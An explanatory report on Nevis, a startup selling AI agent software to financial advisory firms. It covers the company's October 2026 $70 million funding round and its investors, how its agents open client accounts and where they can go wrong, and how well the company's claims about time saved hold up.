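# Nevis and its $70 million funding round for AI software for wealth advisers

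## What is Nevis, and what did it announce in October 2026?

Nevis is a New York company that sells AI software to financial advisory firms. Three former executives of the digital bank Revolut founded it in late 2024. On 26 October 2026, Nevis announced that it had raised $70 million in a Series B, a startup's second major round of venture funding. EQT Ventures led the round, and the broker Charles Schwab was among the new investors. The round brings Nevis's total funding to $110 million. It values the company at $500 million, according to an unnamed source cited in *Former Revolut execs raise $70 million* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

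The software handles an adviser's paperwork, such as opening a client's account or preparing for a meeting. Firms would pay for that largely because of how the American advice business divides its work.

### Advisory firms, custodians and client records

Nevis sells mainly to registered investment advisers (RIAs). An RIA is a firm registered to give investment advice, either with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or, if it is small, with a state. It must legally act in its clients' interest. This obligation, called the fiduciary standard, applies throughout the relationship, not just to individual transactions (InvestmentNews, *RIA industry hits record highs across the board in 2025*, 2026).

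Most RIAs are small businesses. According to the Investment Adviser Association's *2026 Investment Adviser Industry Snapshot Shows Continued Growth in Demand* (2026), 16,544 firms were registered with the SEC in 2025 and managed a total of $176.8 trillion. That total includes hedge fund managers and other very large firms, and the 260 largest held 72.3% of it. Firms that mostly serve individuals had an average of eight employees and $424 million of client money.

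The customers Nevis names are large firms. A week before the funding round, Cohen (2026) reported in *Focus adds Nevis as advisor AI tools face potential overlap* that Focus Financial Partners has more than $570 billion in client assets and 6,300 staff across 330 locations. United Capital, an earlier customer, manages $24 billion for more than 14,000 clients.

An RIA does not normally hold its clients' money. US rules require advisers with control over client assets to keep them, with a few exceptions, at a custodian, which is usually a bank or a broker. So a client who hires an RIA ends up with an account at a company like Schwab or Fidelity, and gives the RIA permission to trade in it. Focus Partners Wealth, the RIA business within Focus, uses both of those custodians, Cohen found from its regulatory filings. More than 16,000 RIAs use Schwab. (This does not mean that Schwab serves nearly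 every firm in the SEC's count, since small firms on state registers can use it too.)

Having one firm advise clients and another hold their money protects the clients, but it creates work for the RIA. Its staff have to collect each new client's details, enter them in the custodian's forms, get signatures and follow up on anything returned with an error.

Most firms keep client records in separate customer relationship management (CRM) software, a database of who the clients are, what they said at the last meeting and what the firm promised to do about it. Financial planning, portfolio reporting, email and file storage usually have their own programs too. Carolina Brochado, the head of EQT Ventures, told Grigera Naón that an average adviser deals with about seven outdated systems, and Mark Swan, Nevis's chief executive, said eight to ten. Both have a reason to make the number sound large,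 but the complaint is an old one in the industry. It is known as the "swivel chair" problem because each tool has its own login and screen, and advisers spend the day turning from one to the next. Ben Henry-Moreland and Michael Kitces, who describe the problem in InvestmentNews' *Nevis raises $70M* (2026), add that software makers have made it worse, because nearly all of them want theirs to be the program advisers keep open all day.

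RIAs care about the lost hours because of how they charge. Their usual fee is a percentage of the money they manage for a client. In 2024, 95.5% of SEC-registered firms offered this kind of fee, although only 17% relied on it alone, according to InvestmentNews' *Asset-based fees remain dominant, fixed and hourly models gaining ground among RIAs* (2025). Such fees make up 72.4% of advisers' compensation, according to Cerulli's *More Than 72% of Financial Advisors Are Compensated by Fee-Based Models* (2025).

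Suppose a firm charges clients 1% of their assets a year. A client with $1 million brings in $10,000 whether the staff spend 20 hours on the account or 60. The firm can't bill for the extra 40 hours, so software that removes them either cuts its costs or frees its staff to take on another client. A lawyer who bills by the hour would have much less reason to buy such software.

An AI agent is software built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that takes a series of actions in other programs to finish a task. Many advisers already use an AI notetaker, which records or transcribes a client meeting and drafts the summary, the follow-up email and the list of tasks, but a person still has to do the tasks. An agent would start on them, for example by correcting an address in the CRM and filling in a form for the custodian.

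Vendors mix agents with more ordinary code. *AI operating system race heats up as Nevis raises $70 million* (Almazora, 2026) describes how a competitor, Zeplyn, does this. Its agents interpret information and choose the next step within set limits, while fixed rules check the data and update the firm's systems. The process also stops at points the firm has picked so that a designated person can approve the next step.

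### From Revolut to the first $40 million

Swan founded Nevis with Philipp Burda, its chief product officer, and Ivan Chalov, its chief operating officer. The fullest account of the three is Boidock's profile *Bringing AI to Wealth Management*, published by Sequoia Capital, a venture firm with an interest in Nevis as its first big investor. According to the profile, they met at Revolut. Burda joined after about a decade in academia and ran the bank's work on financial crime, then data science for its retail product, then its generative AI projects. Chalov had been a trader at an investment bank and rose at Revolut from data scientist to general manager of the retail business. Swan, who comes from Aberdeen, arrived in the summer of 2021 to find that his assigned manager had left. Chalov told him that he would report to Chalov instead.

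Investors have emphasized the founders' experience, sometimes slightly too much. ICONIQ's *Partnering with Nevis*, a post published when the firm invested in the company, credits Swan with years as an investor evaluating wealth management businesses before Revolut. Swan was 27 in December 2025 and joined Revolut at 22 or 23, so those years must have been few. The Revolut experience is easier to believe and more relevant to the product. Grigera Naón reports that Swan led a project there that used early OpenAI models to automate back-office work, and came away thinking that traditional financial firms would struggle to build such tools themselves.

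Accounts differ on how the founders left Revolut. Grigera Naón writes that the three left together to work on Nevis. According to Boidock, Swan left first, in spring 2024, without a settled idea for a company, and Burda and Chalov encouraged him to stay in touch. Sequoia agreed to invest in September 2024, and the other two resigned shortly afterwards.

Boidock's version is probably more accurate because it gives dates, draws on interviews with all three founders, and fits the October 2024 launch date that Grigera Naón gives. But it also places Sequoia's investment at the very start of the company, which suits Sequoia. "Left together" may just be shorthand for two departures a few months apart.

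That first cheque was part of a $5 million seed round, a small early investment that pays for the first version of a product. A Sequoia recruiter had already put Swan on a list of "prefounders", people who seemed likely to start a company one day, and George Robson, one of the partners who took up the deal, had himself worked at Revolut until 2020. The founders first planned to sell in the United Kingdom, but Robson and another partner, Luciana Lixandru, pressed them to look at larger markets where firms were adopting AI faster. They settled on the United States, where they judged that advisers had the same problems and were more willing to try something new.

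Nevis worked without publicity for its first year, until it announced a $35 million Series A from Sequoia, ICONIQ and Ribbit Capital in December 2025. Lixandru joined the board. Its named customers at that point were United Capital, Apollon Wealth Management and GC Wealth, a firm for very rich families. Swan had won some of them by visiting in person. To see Apollon's chief operating officer, he flew to Tampa and drove four hours to Miami for a half-hour appointment, which became a strategy meeting lasting several hours.

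Nevis said the Series A came less than a year after the seed round, but the dates for the two rounds, September 2024 and December 2025, are more than a year apart. The most likely explanation is that the Series A closed some months before Nevis announced it, as often happens with companies in stealth.

Swan used the occasion to distinguish Nevis from companies that want software to give the advice. In Bloomberg Law's *Sequoia Bets on AI Startup to Ease Wealth Advisers’ Grunt Work* (2025), he said that AI would not replace the adviser: "I fully will die on that hill." Swan has a commercial reason to take this position, since Nevis's customers are advisers. Nevis intends to automate the administration around the advice.

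Henry-Moreland and Kitces describe Nevis in late 2025 as more of a notetaking and meeting support tool. By autumn 2026, they saw an interface that sits on top of a firm's other programs and runs work across them, with "a sprinkling of AI agents". But Nevis said in December 2025 that its platform could already complete tasks from start to finish, including opening accounts at custodians.

### Who put in the $70 million

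By Series B, a company normally has paying customers and is raising money to expand. *Inside Iconiq Growth, one of Silicon Valley's most mysterious venture capital funds* (Mathews, 2024) reported that ICONIQ's venture arm makes about half of its first investments at Series B, when a startup has around $10 million in annual revenue. It invested in Nevis one round earlier than that.

| Round | Date | Amount | Investors | Investor joining the board |
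|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | September 2024 | $5 million | Sequoia Capital (lead) | – |
| Series A | Announced December 2025 | $35 million | Sequoia Capital, ICONIQ, Ribbit Capital | Luciana Lixandru, Sequoia |
| Series B | Announced 26 October 2026 | $70 million | EQT Ventures (lead), Charles Schwab, QuantumLight, Sequoia Capital, ICONIQ, Ribbit Capital | Carolina Brochado, EQT Ventures |

EQT Ventures, part of the investment group EQT, describes itself as an early-stage fund that backs founders from the seed stage onwards. Its past investments include the AI company Parloa and the delivery company Wolt. Brochado, who runs the fund, is joining Nevis's board. She told Grigera Naón that Nevis attracted her because one platform could do the work of the several systems an adviser now uses.

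Almazora describes Schwab as a strategic investor, meaning a company that invests in a startup both for a financial return and because the startup matters to its own business. Schwab is a custodian that already holds client accounts for thousands of the firms Nevis wants to sell to, and Nevis's software needs to work with those accounts.

The third new investor, QuantumLight, is a venture firm co-founded by Nik Storonsky, Revolut's founder and chief executive. It closed a $500 million second fund in August 2026. The firm's selling point is that it uses software rather than partners to choose investments. Its model screens companies at scale and generates investment decisions from data, according to The Next Web's *Revolut’s Nik Storonsky closes a $500m fund for his algorithm-run venture firm* (2026). If the firm followed that method with Nevis, Storonsky's opinion of the three founders, who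 used to work for him, may not have affected the decision, though this is hard to tell from outside.

Sequoia, ICONIQ and Ribbit all put in more money. Ribbit specialises in financial technology and was also an early backer of Revolut. It joined Revolut's $66 million Series B in July 2017, according to Balderton (2017), another Revolut investor.

ICONIQ is best known as a wealth manager for technology billionaires. In 2024, Mathews reported, it looked after some $60 billion for fewer than 300 families. Its typical client had more than $250 million to invest with it. ICONIQ says it has seen firsthand how old and disconnected tools limit what advisers can do. That is plausible for a wealth manager, although a firm with about 500 staff for so few families is very different from an eight-person RIA. ICONIQ has also invested in another company that serves advisers, Altruist, a custodian that competes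 with Schwab.

These investors are fairly closely connected through Revolut. Ribbit knew the company from its early years, Robson at Sequoia had worked there, and Storonsky still runs it. They are well placed to judge whether the founders can build a financial product quickly, but they are also the people most inclined to back them. Their money is therefore weaker evidence of the software's quality than the same sum from strangers would be. EQT Ventures is the exception, with no evident earlier connection to the founders or to wealth management. This matters because EQT led the round, and the lead investor usually negotiates the price that the others pay.

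### What the money is for

Nevis plans to spend the $70 million on more features for its agents, connections to more custodians and wealth management programs, and hiring for its product and sales teams, according to *Nevis raises $70M to expand its AI platform for wealth advisers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The rest depends on the connections. An agent can open an account only at a custodian whose systems it can reach, and a firm like Focus Partners Wealth, with clients at both Schwab and Fidelity, needs it to reach both. Justin Ferri, the chief operating officer of Focus, told Cohen that much of the early work with Nevis is linking it to the custodians, CRM, portfolio management and planning software that Focus's advisers use every day. Each new customer may use a somewhat different set of programs, so Nevis will probably be paying for this work as long as it keeps growing.

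Nevis is still small, with 70 employees and roughly 20 customers, according to Grigera Naón. Boidock says many of the employees, like the founders, came from Revolut. Nevis has now opened a second office in London, where the three founders used to work together.

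## How does the software carry out an adviser's paperwork?

Nevis starts by collecting a firm's client data from the programs that hold it. It uses that data to answer advisers' questions and help with their meetings, and then to run agents that fill in forms and change records in other programs. The agents depend on the earlier steps, so they can't complete a transfer form, for example, if the software never found the client's account number.

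### Collecting the client data

According to ICONIQ, Nevis connects to a firm's CRM and its programs for portfolio reporting, financial planning, custody, communication and file storage. Boidock mentions both email and messaging apps. Engineers call the result a data layer, a single place to look up a client's address or holdings from any of these programs.

Matching records is the hard part. The same client may appear as Bob Chen in the CRM, as "CHEN ROBERT T" at the custodian and under an old work address in the firm's email. The software has to link all three records and keep them separate from those of his son, Robert Chen Jr. ICONIQ does not explain how Nevis does this. A wrong match is worse than a typing error because it puts one client's information in another client's file.

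With the software, staff should no longer have to type the same facts twice. Michael Dodds, president of the advisory firm Dodds Wealth, describes the problem in *Nevis accelerates advisor productivity with Claude*, a promotional page by Anthropic, which makes Claude. He says each of his advisers spends one to two hours a day putting data into the CRM, and each member of his operations staff then spends two to three hours a day entering it again on the custodian's platform.

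It is less clear which copy of the data a firm should rely on when two differ. ICONIQ writes that Nevis's data layer becomes the firm's "system of record", which would make it the master copy. But Crypto Briefing, in an article reposted on Simplify's job board page *Nevis Wealth*, reports that Nevis plugs into a firm's existing CRM and custodians without needing to move the data. If the old CRM stays in use, staff will still correct addresses there, and Nevis will have to update its copy to match.

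Customers seem to be buying the second version. AlTi Global, a wealth manager with $90 billion in assets, told Private Banker International that it chose Nevis partly because the platform works with its existing internal systems. Nevis could never be the master copy for everything, because if its figure for a client's balance differs from Schwab's, Schwab's figure takes precedence.

AlTi also cited Nevis's help during setup, for which Nevis lends its customers engineers. That suggests the connections take some work at each firm.

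Pooling so much client data creates a security risk, because a thief could steal all of it by breaking into one system. Morning Tick, a news site, says Nevis never uses private client data to train AI models and has passed a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an outside accountant tests over a period of months whether a company's data protections work. The audit would not normally test whether an agent fills in a form correctly.

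### Search, meetings and follow-ups

An adviser may want to know what a client once said about selling a lake house. The answer could be in any of several hundred emails and notes, too many to give a language model for every question. The usual solution is retrieval. Software splits the documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. It converts the question the same way, finds the closest passages and gives only those to the model, which writes the answer.

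Nevis has advertised for engineers to work on vector retrieval, according to Hunt UK Visa Sponsors' *About Nevis*, so it probably uses some form of this method. Retrieval works well for the lake house example but poorly for questions like "which clients have no will?", because a missing will leaves no passage to find. To answer those, the software needs a database field that someone has filled in for every client.

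Before an appointment, the software uses the same data to assemble a brief on the client, without the adviser having to ask a question. Boidock says it can also produce reports on investment performance, and Cohen quotes Swan as listing client presentations and financial plans.

Anthropic describes three features that handle the paperwork after a meeting. Nevis's meeting agents transcribe the conversation, correct errors in the transcript and write a summary. Smart Tasks turns what people agreed to do into a to-do list, with a description and a named person for each item. Smart Emails drafts the follow-up message, drawing on earlier meetings and imitating the adviser's writing style.

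Sources differ on who sends that message. According to Nevis's entry in The Wealth Mosaic, a directory of software for wealth managers, the software sends client emails automatically. An adviser at United Capital told Anthropic that the email is ready after the meeting "for me to review and send". Having an adviser review the email is safer, and this account is probably closer to how firms work because it comes from a user.

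Claude does much of the writing. On an undated page, Anthropic names two models that Nevis selected, Opus 4.5 and the smaller, faster Haiku 4.5. The page gives the same $50 billion in client assets that Nevis reported at its Series A, so it probably dates from around then, and Nevis may well have changed models since. Morning Tick reports that by October 2026 Nevis was sending different jobs to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

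Nevis said it chose Claude partly because the model could read a whole meeting transcript at once. With other models, Nevis had to cut transcripts into chunks, which caused errors. For example, a client might say in the tenth minute that an account belongs to her sister, and in the fiftieth that she wants to close "it". A model given only the second half of the transcript can't tell which account she means.

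For its meeting products, Nevis also uses Pydantic AI, a programming toolkit that checks a model's output against a fixed structure. If each task must have a title and an assignee, and the model leaves one out, the toolkit can reject the answer and make the model try again. This prevents incomplete tasks but doesn't catch errors in complete ones.

### From meeting notes to agents

The features described so far produce text for the adviser to read, and an adviser can delete a bad summary. An agent changes records in other programs, so its mistakes are harder to undo.

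Agents generally work in a loop. The language model receives a goal, such as updating a client's address, and a list of tools it may use. One tool might look up a client in the CRM and another fill in a custodian's form. The model picks a tool, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next one. This continues until the job is done or the model needs help from a person.

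The best way for the tools to reach another program is through an official connection, which lets the two exchange data directly. Without one, an agent may have to click through a website as a person would, which any redesign can break, or fill in a PDF for someone to upload. Morning Tick reports that Nevis automates account opening at both Schwab and Fidelity, but not which method it uses.

According to the same article, Nevis handles client onboarding, account maintenance and moving money between accounts. "Moving money" could mean that an agent submits the transfer, or only that it prepares the request for a person to send. The difference matters because Schwab restricts what outside agents may do with client accounts.

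Accounts differ on the order in which Nevis built its products. Henry-Moreland and Kitces say the meeting tool came first and the agents later. In InvestmentNews' *Nevis raises $35 million to eliminate advisors' admin work* (2026), they compared the early product to the notetakers Jump and Zocks. Anthropic says Nevis began with back-office work and then moved on to tools that advisers use themselves.

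The details on Anthropic's page fit the columnists' version better. The page describes only the meeting, email and search features at any length. Customers mostly discuss operations in terms of what they expect, such as the GC Wealth executive who expects Nevis to eliminate thousands of hours of manual work. Burda did tell Anthropic that Nevis was already using Claude in live agents, so perhaps a few early customers had them while most users saw only the meeting tools.

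Nevis's newer product seems to build workflows from the data it pulls in and use agents to automate and repeat them, according to InvestmentNews' *Nevis Raises $70M. Is the Market for an AI Hub Big Enough?* (2026). Kitces, one of the article's two columnists, is head of planning strategy at Focus Partners Wealth, Nevis's largest named customer.

In December 2025, Nevis acquired Ledra AI, a startup working on voice and conversational AI, to build an agent that people can talk to, Morning Tick reports.

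Burda has harshly criticized competitors that promise too much, telling Boidock that some AI companies offer firms "an army of digital workers" and then keep delaying the product. Whether Nevis can do better will become clear at Focus Financial Partners, which announced on 15 October 2026 that Nevis would be its AI platform across the company. Ferri told Cohen that the first jobs would be account opening and client onboarding.

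### Opening an account, step by step

Account opening is a good test because it uses nearly every part of the software. Suppose Ruth, who is 62, tells her adviser in a meeting that she has retired. She wants to move the savings in her former employer's retirement plan into an individual retirement account (IRA) at Schwab. Her husband died last year, and she wants her daughter Erin to inherit the money.

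The firm first needs Ruth's details, including her address, date of birth, Social Security number and employment status. The onboarding company Dispatch estimates that opening a single account can involve more than 150 data points (reported in Greenberg, 2026, *AI account opening is Jump's next push beyond advisor notetaking*). Many of Ruth's details will already be in the CRM or her stored documents, and the newest will be in the meeting transcript.

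Next, someone has to choose the type of account. Ruth has not yet paid tax on her savings. In a traditional IRA, they stay untaxed until she withdraws them. If they go into a Roth IRA, the whole amount counts as taxable income that year. The adviser should make this decision, because the two applications look much alike, and software could fill in the wrong one perfectly and leave Ruth with a very large tax bill.

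The forms depend on which account is chosen. Ruth will probably need an application, a form naming Erin as beneficiary, an authorization for the RIA to trade in the account and a request to the old plan to release the money. The software copies each fact into the right box and checks for gaps. It might find that nobody has Erin's date of birth. Asking Ruth for it at this stage takes a minute, but if Schwab finds the gap, the delay could be days.

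A staff member then compares the forms with what Ruth asked for and approves them. Ruth signs electronically, and the firm submits the package. Schwab either opens the account or returns the application as "not in good order", the industry's phrase for paperwork with something missing or wrong. If Schwab returns it, the firm has to find the problem, fix it and perhaps ask Ruth to sign again. An agent could read the rejection and propose a correction, but a person should approve any change to a form that Ruth has already signed.

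Nevis has publicly claimed about half of these steps. The others are general industry practice, which its software presumably follows in some form.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Collect the client's details | Nevis lists automated data collection (The Wealth Mosaic) |
| Choose the account type and forms | General practice |
| Fill in the forms | Nevis's agents process account-opening paperwork (TechStartups, on Simplify) |
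| Find gaps and errors | General practice |
| Have a person approve | General practice |
| Obtain signatures | Nevis's agents coordinate signatures (TechStartups, on Simplify) |
| Submit to the custodian | Nevis lists automated submissions (The Wealth Mosaic) |
| Handle a rejection | General practice |

Unfortunately, the steps Nevis has said least about are the ones that require judgment or catch mistakes.

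Jump, a competitor that Focus also uses, has published more about its own version. Greenberg reports that Jump began a limited test on 14 September 2026, covering applications to Schwab and Fidelity. The software prepares the application, checks it as it goes and sends it for electronic signature while the client is still in the meeting. Jump's chief executive, Parker Ence, described the result as a "reviewed application", so a person apparently looks at it before the client signs.

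Jump says this takes about ten minutes, instead of two hours of manual work spread over eight to 15 days. The comparison is a little generous, since ten minutes can hardly include the custodian's own review. But if two hours of work take more than a week, most of the delay is waiting, often for a client to answer a question or sign something. Typing faster would therefore barely help, but asking for Erin's date of birth while Ruth is still in the room could save days.

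Nevis makes a more modest claim for its own software, that firms can open accounts in days instead of weeks.

### Where it goes wrong

The CRM still names Ruth's husband as her beneficiary, but the transcript names Erin. Using the newest information would give the right answer here, but that rule can fail if a program copied an old record yesterday and gave it a new date. If the husband's name goes on the form, Schwab may have no reason to reject it, because every box is filled in and his details are real. The mistake might go unnoticed until Ruth dies, when the money could go to her estate instead of directly to Erin.

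The transcript can be wrong too. "Erin" and "Aaron" sound the same in many American accents, and "fifteen thousand" is easily mistaken for "fifty thousand". Nevis's software corrects transcripts. This should work when only one reading makes sense, as with "Ross IRA", which is surely "Roth IRA", but it can't help as much when both readings are plausible. Henry-Moreland and Kitces point out that advisers therefore still have to check the summaries, emails and tasks against what people actually said. This checking uses up some of the time the software saves.

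Some connections will be missing. Ruth's old retirement plan might require a phone call or a paper form before it releases the money. The agent then has to stop and tell someone. If it doesn't, Ruth ends up with an empty account and a job marked as finished.

Some manual work presumably remains even at Schwab, since S&P Capital IQ, in an item on Simplify, reports that the two companies plan deeper integrations to reduce it.

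Small errors also add up. If a job has *n* steps that must all be right, and each step independently has a probability *p* of being right, then the whole job is right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a ten-step job is right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), so about one job in ten contains a mistake. The probability of getting everything right is much lower if the software has to fill in all 150 of an application's data points correctly.

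| Accuracy of each item | All 10 right | All 150 right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 86% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

Real errors tend to cluster. If the software opens the wrong client's record, it will get dozens of boxes wrong at once. For the same average accuracy, clustering leaves more forms with no errors but puts more errors on each of the others. This partly helps, because a form full of someone else's details is easier to spot than one wrong digit.

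The formula also applies to people. Operations staff who copy 150 items by hand make mistakes, and custodians were sending back applications long before anyone used AI. To be worth buying, an agent needs to make fewer or less costly mistakes than the staff do, but it doesn't need to be perfect.

### Rules and approvals

The mix of agents, fixed rules and human approvals that Almazora describes at Zeplyn is a sensible response to these problems.

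In Ruth's case, an agent would read the transcript and propose Erin as the beneficiary. Ordinary code would then check that Erin's Social Security number has nine digits, that her date of birth is in the past and that the beneficiaries' shares add up to 100%. It would write the new value into the firm's records only after those checks. Engineers can test ordinary code thoroughly because it does the same thing every time, whereas a language model may give different answers to the same question.

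Suppose such checks catch nine errors in ten, and staff correct each one. A step that was 99% accurate becomes 99.9% accurate, and the share of ten-step jobs completed without an error rises from about 90% to about 99%.

Rules are best at catching values that are impossible or inconsistent. Ruth's late husband had a valid Social Security number and a date of birth in the past. A rule could flag beneficiaries who have died, but only if somebody had recorded his death in the data it checks, so catching this kind of error takes a person who knows Ruth.

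The best time for that person to check the form is just before Ruth signs, when it is complete and still easy to correct. More approvals are not always better, because someone who has approved fifty correct forms in a row may not read the next one carefully, and each extra pause uses up time that the software was supposed to save. Showing each answer beside its source would help, so that the reviewer sees "Erin" next to the sentence in which Ruth named her.

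Zeplyn also records an owner, a status and a history for every workflow, so firms can see when a job is half-finished, such as an account that is open but empty. Another competitor, Tandems, lets firms switch off a single skill, a single AI model or all AI activity at once, which would limit the damage after an error. These details come from the vendors' own product descriptions, and Almazora gives no figures for how often the safeguards work.

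It is hard to tell how closely Nevis follows this pattern. Swan talks about agents that complete work "end-to-end", and told Anthropic that he sees Claude powering "fully autonomous" operations, but United Capital's adviser still reviews emails before they go out. Both could be true, since a firm could let agents update a phone number without approval but require it for anything a client signs.

### How often does Nevis get it wrong?

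Neither Anthropic's page nor the press coverage of the funding round gives an error rate for Nevis's agents.

Burda says Nevis chose its models by building its own tests from invented examples that resemble advisers' everyday tasks, and that Claude did better on them than other models. Anthropic adds that Claude had "materially lower hallucination rates", meaning it made things up less often. Anthropic gives no scores and does not name the other models.

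Synthetic tests are a reasonable choice because they keep real clients' data out of the process, and the testers know the right answers because they wrote the questions. But invented records tend to be tidier than real ones, which may contain years of duplicates and half-finished updates. A comparison between models also can't show how well the whole product works once it is connected to a firm's CRM and two custodians. Anthropic, which published the results, also has a commercial interest in them because it sells the model that won.

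Nevis says its agents have completed more than 100,000 operational tasks. This shows that firms are using them, but the total doesn't measure how reliable they are. If 1% of those tasks contained a mistake, there would be more than 1,000 mistakes. How much they mattered would depend on what Nevis counts as a task, since the wrong beneficiary on an IRA could cost a family a lot of money, while an awkward sentence in a draft email is trivial.

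A more useful figure would be the share of Nevis's account applications that custodians accept the first time, compared with the share for those staff prepare by hand. It would miss errors like the one with Ruth's husband, which give a custodian no reason to reject the application. But it should be fairly easy to collect, since Schwab and Fidelity decide which applications to send back.

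## How much time does it save, and would that ease a shortage of advisers?

By Nevis's own estimate, its software saves advisers up to 10 hours a week and raises the number of meetings they hold with potential clients by 30%. Nevis also says that opening an account now takes days, not weeks. Almazora and Stanciuc both attribute the first two figures to the company, and neither explains how Nevis arrived at them.

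"Up to 10 hours" describes the best case, so the typical saving could be much lower. Nevis's earlier figure was for the average adviser, whom it expected to save more than five hours a week, according to Anthropic. The top of Anthropic's page presents this as time already saved, but the text below makes clear that it was a forecast. The increase from five hours to ten may therefore reflect a change in wording more than an improvement in the software.

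Nevis also expected advisers to go from 100 clients to more than 200 over time. Doubling the number of clients without working longer means halving the time each one takes, and saving five hours a week falls far short of that. An adviser who spends 40 hours a week on 100 clients, and now needs only 35, has room for about 14 more. Even if only half of the 40 hours depended on the number of clients, the five hours saved would make room for only about 33 more.

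The 30% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many meetings advisers held before. An adviser who met one prospective client a week would now meet an extra one about every three weeks. Also, firms that buy new software are often trying to grow and might have added those meetings anyway. Faster account opening is good for clients but probably saves few working hours, since most of the old delay was waiting.

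### Do advisers spend 80% of their time on administration?

Swan told Grigera Naón that advisers could spend up to 80% of their day on administrative work. Anthropic's page gives the same number with the words "it's estimated", but doesn't identify who estimated it.

It may come from misreading how little time advisers spend in meetings. Kitces Research, the survey arm of the trade website Kitces.com, found that advisers spend about 20% of their time in client meetings. In their March column for InvestmentNews, Henry-Moreland and Kitces list what fills the other 80%: preparing for meetings, writing financial plans, researching and managing investments, marketing, client service, and administration such as scheduling and bookkeeping. Much of this is skilled work. A client who pays for a retirement plan is paying for the hours the adviser spends preparing it as well as the meeting where they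 discuss it.

Other surveys give different figures for the share of time advisers spend with clients, partly because they count different things. Tenenbaum, who directs adviser research at Kitces.com, reports from 2024 survey data that the typical senior adviser spent 17% of the week in client meetings, rising to 24% on teams with more than $1 million of revenue per adviser. *From Insight to Action* (2026), by the large brokerage network LPL, puts the share of the day spent on clients and prospects at 41%, which probably includes calls and emails. LPL estimates that software could automate 60% of the remaining work, which would be 35% of the day, or 14 hours in a 40-hour week. But LPL offers AI tools to its own advisers, and its estimate is of what software could do, not what it does now.

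In Sequoia's profile of the company, Boidock writes that Nevis's tools give wealth managers 80% of their time back. That would be 32 hours of a 40-hour week, more than three times Nevis's own highest claim. Boidock seems to have confused the time advisers supposedly spend on administration with the time the software saves.

Saving ten hours a week is believable for some advisers, though. Michael Dodds says each adviser at his firm spends five to ten hours a week entering data into the CRM. An adviser who spends ten hours on it would save all ten if they never had to do it again. Advisers whose assistants already enter the data would save much less.

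### What could an adviser do with ten hours?

Henry-Moreland and Kitces doubt that software like Nevis will free enough time to matter. They estimate that an extra two-hour client meeting takes five to six hours in total, because it needs preparation and follow-up and usually produces new tasks. Saving ten hours a week would therefore allow at most two more meetings.

Advisers will also spend some of those hours learning the software, operating it, checking what it produced and working out what happened when it fails. The columnists give no figure for this, but if it took four hours a week, the ten hours would shrink to six, enough for one more meeting.

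Their estimate may be a little pessimistic, because it assumes that preparation and follow-up for the new meetings take as long as before. If the software cut those three or four hours to one, each extra meeting would need only three hours.

| Hours saved | Hours spent checking | Extra meetings at 6 hours each | At 5 hours | At 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
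| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One extra meeting a week could matter, because the columnists say that advisers with at least $1 million of revenue spend only about three hours a week more in meetings than other advisers. If meetings cause the higher revenue, even the smaller gains in the table would be worth a lot of money.

It is not clear that giving advisers more time for clients would raise their revenue. According to Tenenbaum, revenue per adviser rises from $300,000 for those who spend less than 10% of the week with clients to a peak of $775,000 for those who spend about 40%. But an adviser with many wealthy clients will have both high revenue and a full calendar, while one with few clients who frees up five hours still has to find people to meet.

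### Hiring an assistant instead

Kitces Research found that advisers gain more from handing work to support staff than from doing it faster with software. The main reason is that support staff take responsibility for the result. An assistant who opens an account also checks the forms, chases the custodian and deals with any rejection. An adviser who uses software often still has to do those tasks.

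In Tenenbaum's data, the median adviser working entirely alone brings in $182,500 a year, while the median solo adviser with support brings in more than $500,000. The most productive arrangement is a team of a senior adviser, an associate adviser and a client service associate, with about $1.24 million of revenue. Advisers on such teams spend 20% of their time in client meetings, compared with 10% for those working alone. Spending on technology, by contrast, has little relationship with revenue per adviser.

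Hiring an assistant probably explains only part of this revenue gap. An assistant costs money, so advisers tend to hire one after they have built up a good number of clients. Tenenbaum says this often happens at around 30 to 40 households. To some extent, then, the higher revenue comes before the assistant. The gap is also smaller per person. If the supported adviser has one assistant, $500,000 is $250,000 each, or 37% more than the adviser working alone.

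Kitces has interests on both sides of this argument, since he co-founded a recruitment firm, New Planner Recruiting, and is an executive at one of Nevis's customers. The survey's date is a bigger limitation, because in 2024 most advisers' software could store information or draft text but could not complete a task in another program. If agents can also take over checking and following up, they will be more like a human assistant than the software in Tenenbaum's data.

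The columnists accept that software may help support staff more than advisers. They compare it with robo-adviser technology, which automates trading and rebalancing. Support staff had usually done that work, so most of the time saved was theirs.

Dodds's figures fit this well. Each member of his operations staff spends 10 to 15 hours a week re-entering data on the custodian's platform, more than the advisers spend on their own data entry. At a firm with four such employees, this work would take about ten hours a day, more than one full-time job. Removing it would let the firm take on more clients before hiring a fifth person, but the saving would be worth at most what that person would cost. The advisers would gain time only if the staff then took over some of their work.

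### What firms have reported

The most relevant test at a Nevis customer, Focus, involved a different product, Jump's AI assistant. Before choosing Jump, Focus ran an eight-week pilot with 40 advisers and two vendors, according to InvestmentNews' *Focus Financial rolls out Jump AI to 800 advisors after pilot* (2026). Participants surveyed afterward reported that Jump cut the time they spent on meeting preparation, note-taking, documentation and follow-up tasks by 70%.

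This is better evidence than a vendor's estimate, because Focus was the buyer and was comparing two products. But the advisers estimated their own time, and Focus has not said how many hours these tasks took before, how the other vendor's product performed, or whether advisers without either tool also got faster. If Focus split the 40 advisers evenly between the vendors, only about 20 used Jump.

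The 70% figure is roughly in line with Nevis's claim of up to 10 hours. An adviser who spends 17% of a 40-hour week in meetings has time for three or four two-hour meetings. If each meeting involves three to four hours of related work, the total is about 10 to 14 hours, and 70% of that is 7 to 10 hours. To save that much, though, the tool would have to speed up all the related work, including changes to a client's financial plan, which is very different from taking notes.

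Jump makes a similar claim about a pilot at Equitable Advisors, where participants reported saving 10 or more hours a week during "heavy client periods". Like Nevis's figure, this describes the busiest advisers or weeks, where there is the most paperwork to save time on.

In *Agentic AI tests client trust for RIAs as Schwab urges guardrails*, Burton (2026) reports that 9% of advisers in Schwab's benchmarking data said they had avoided a hire because of AI.

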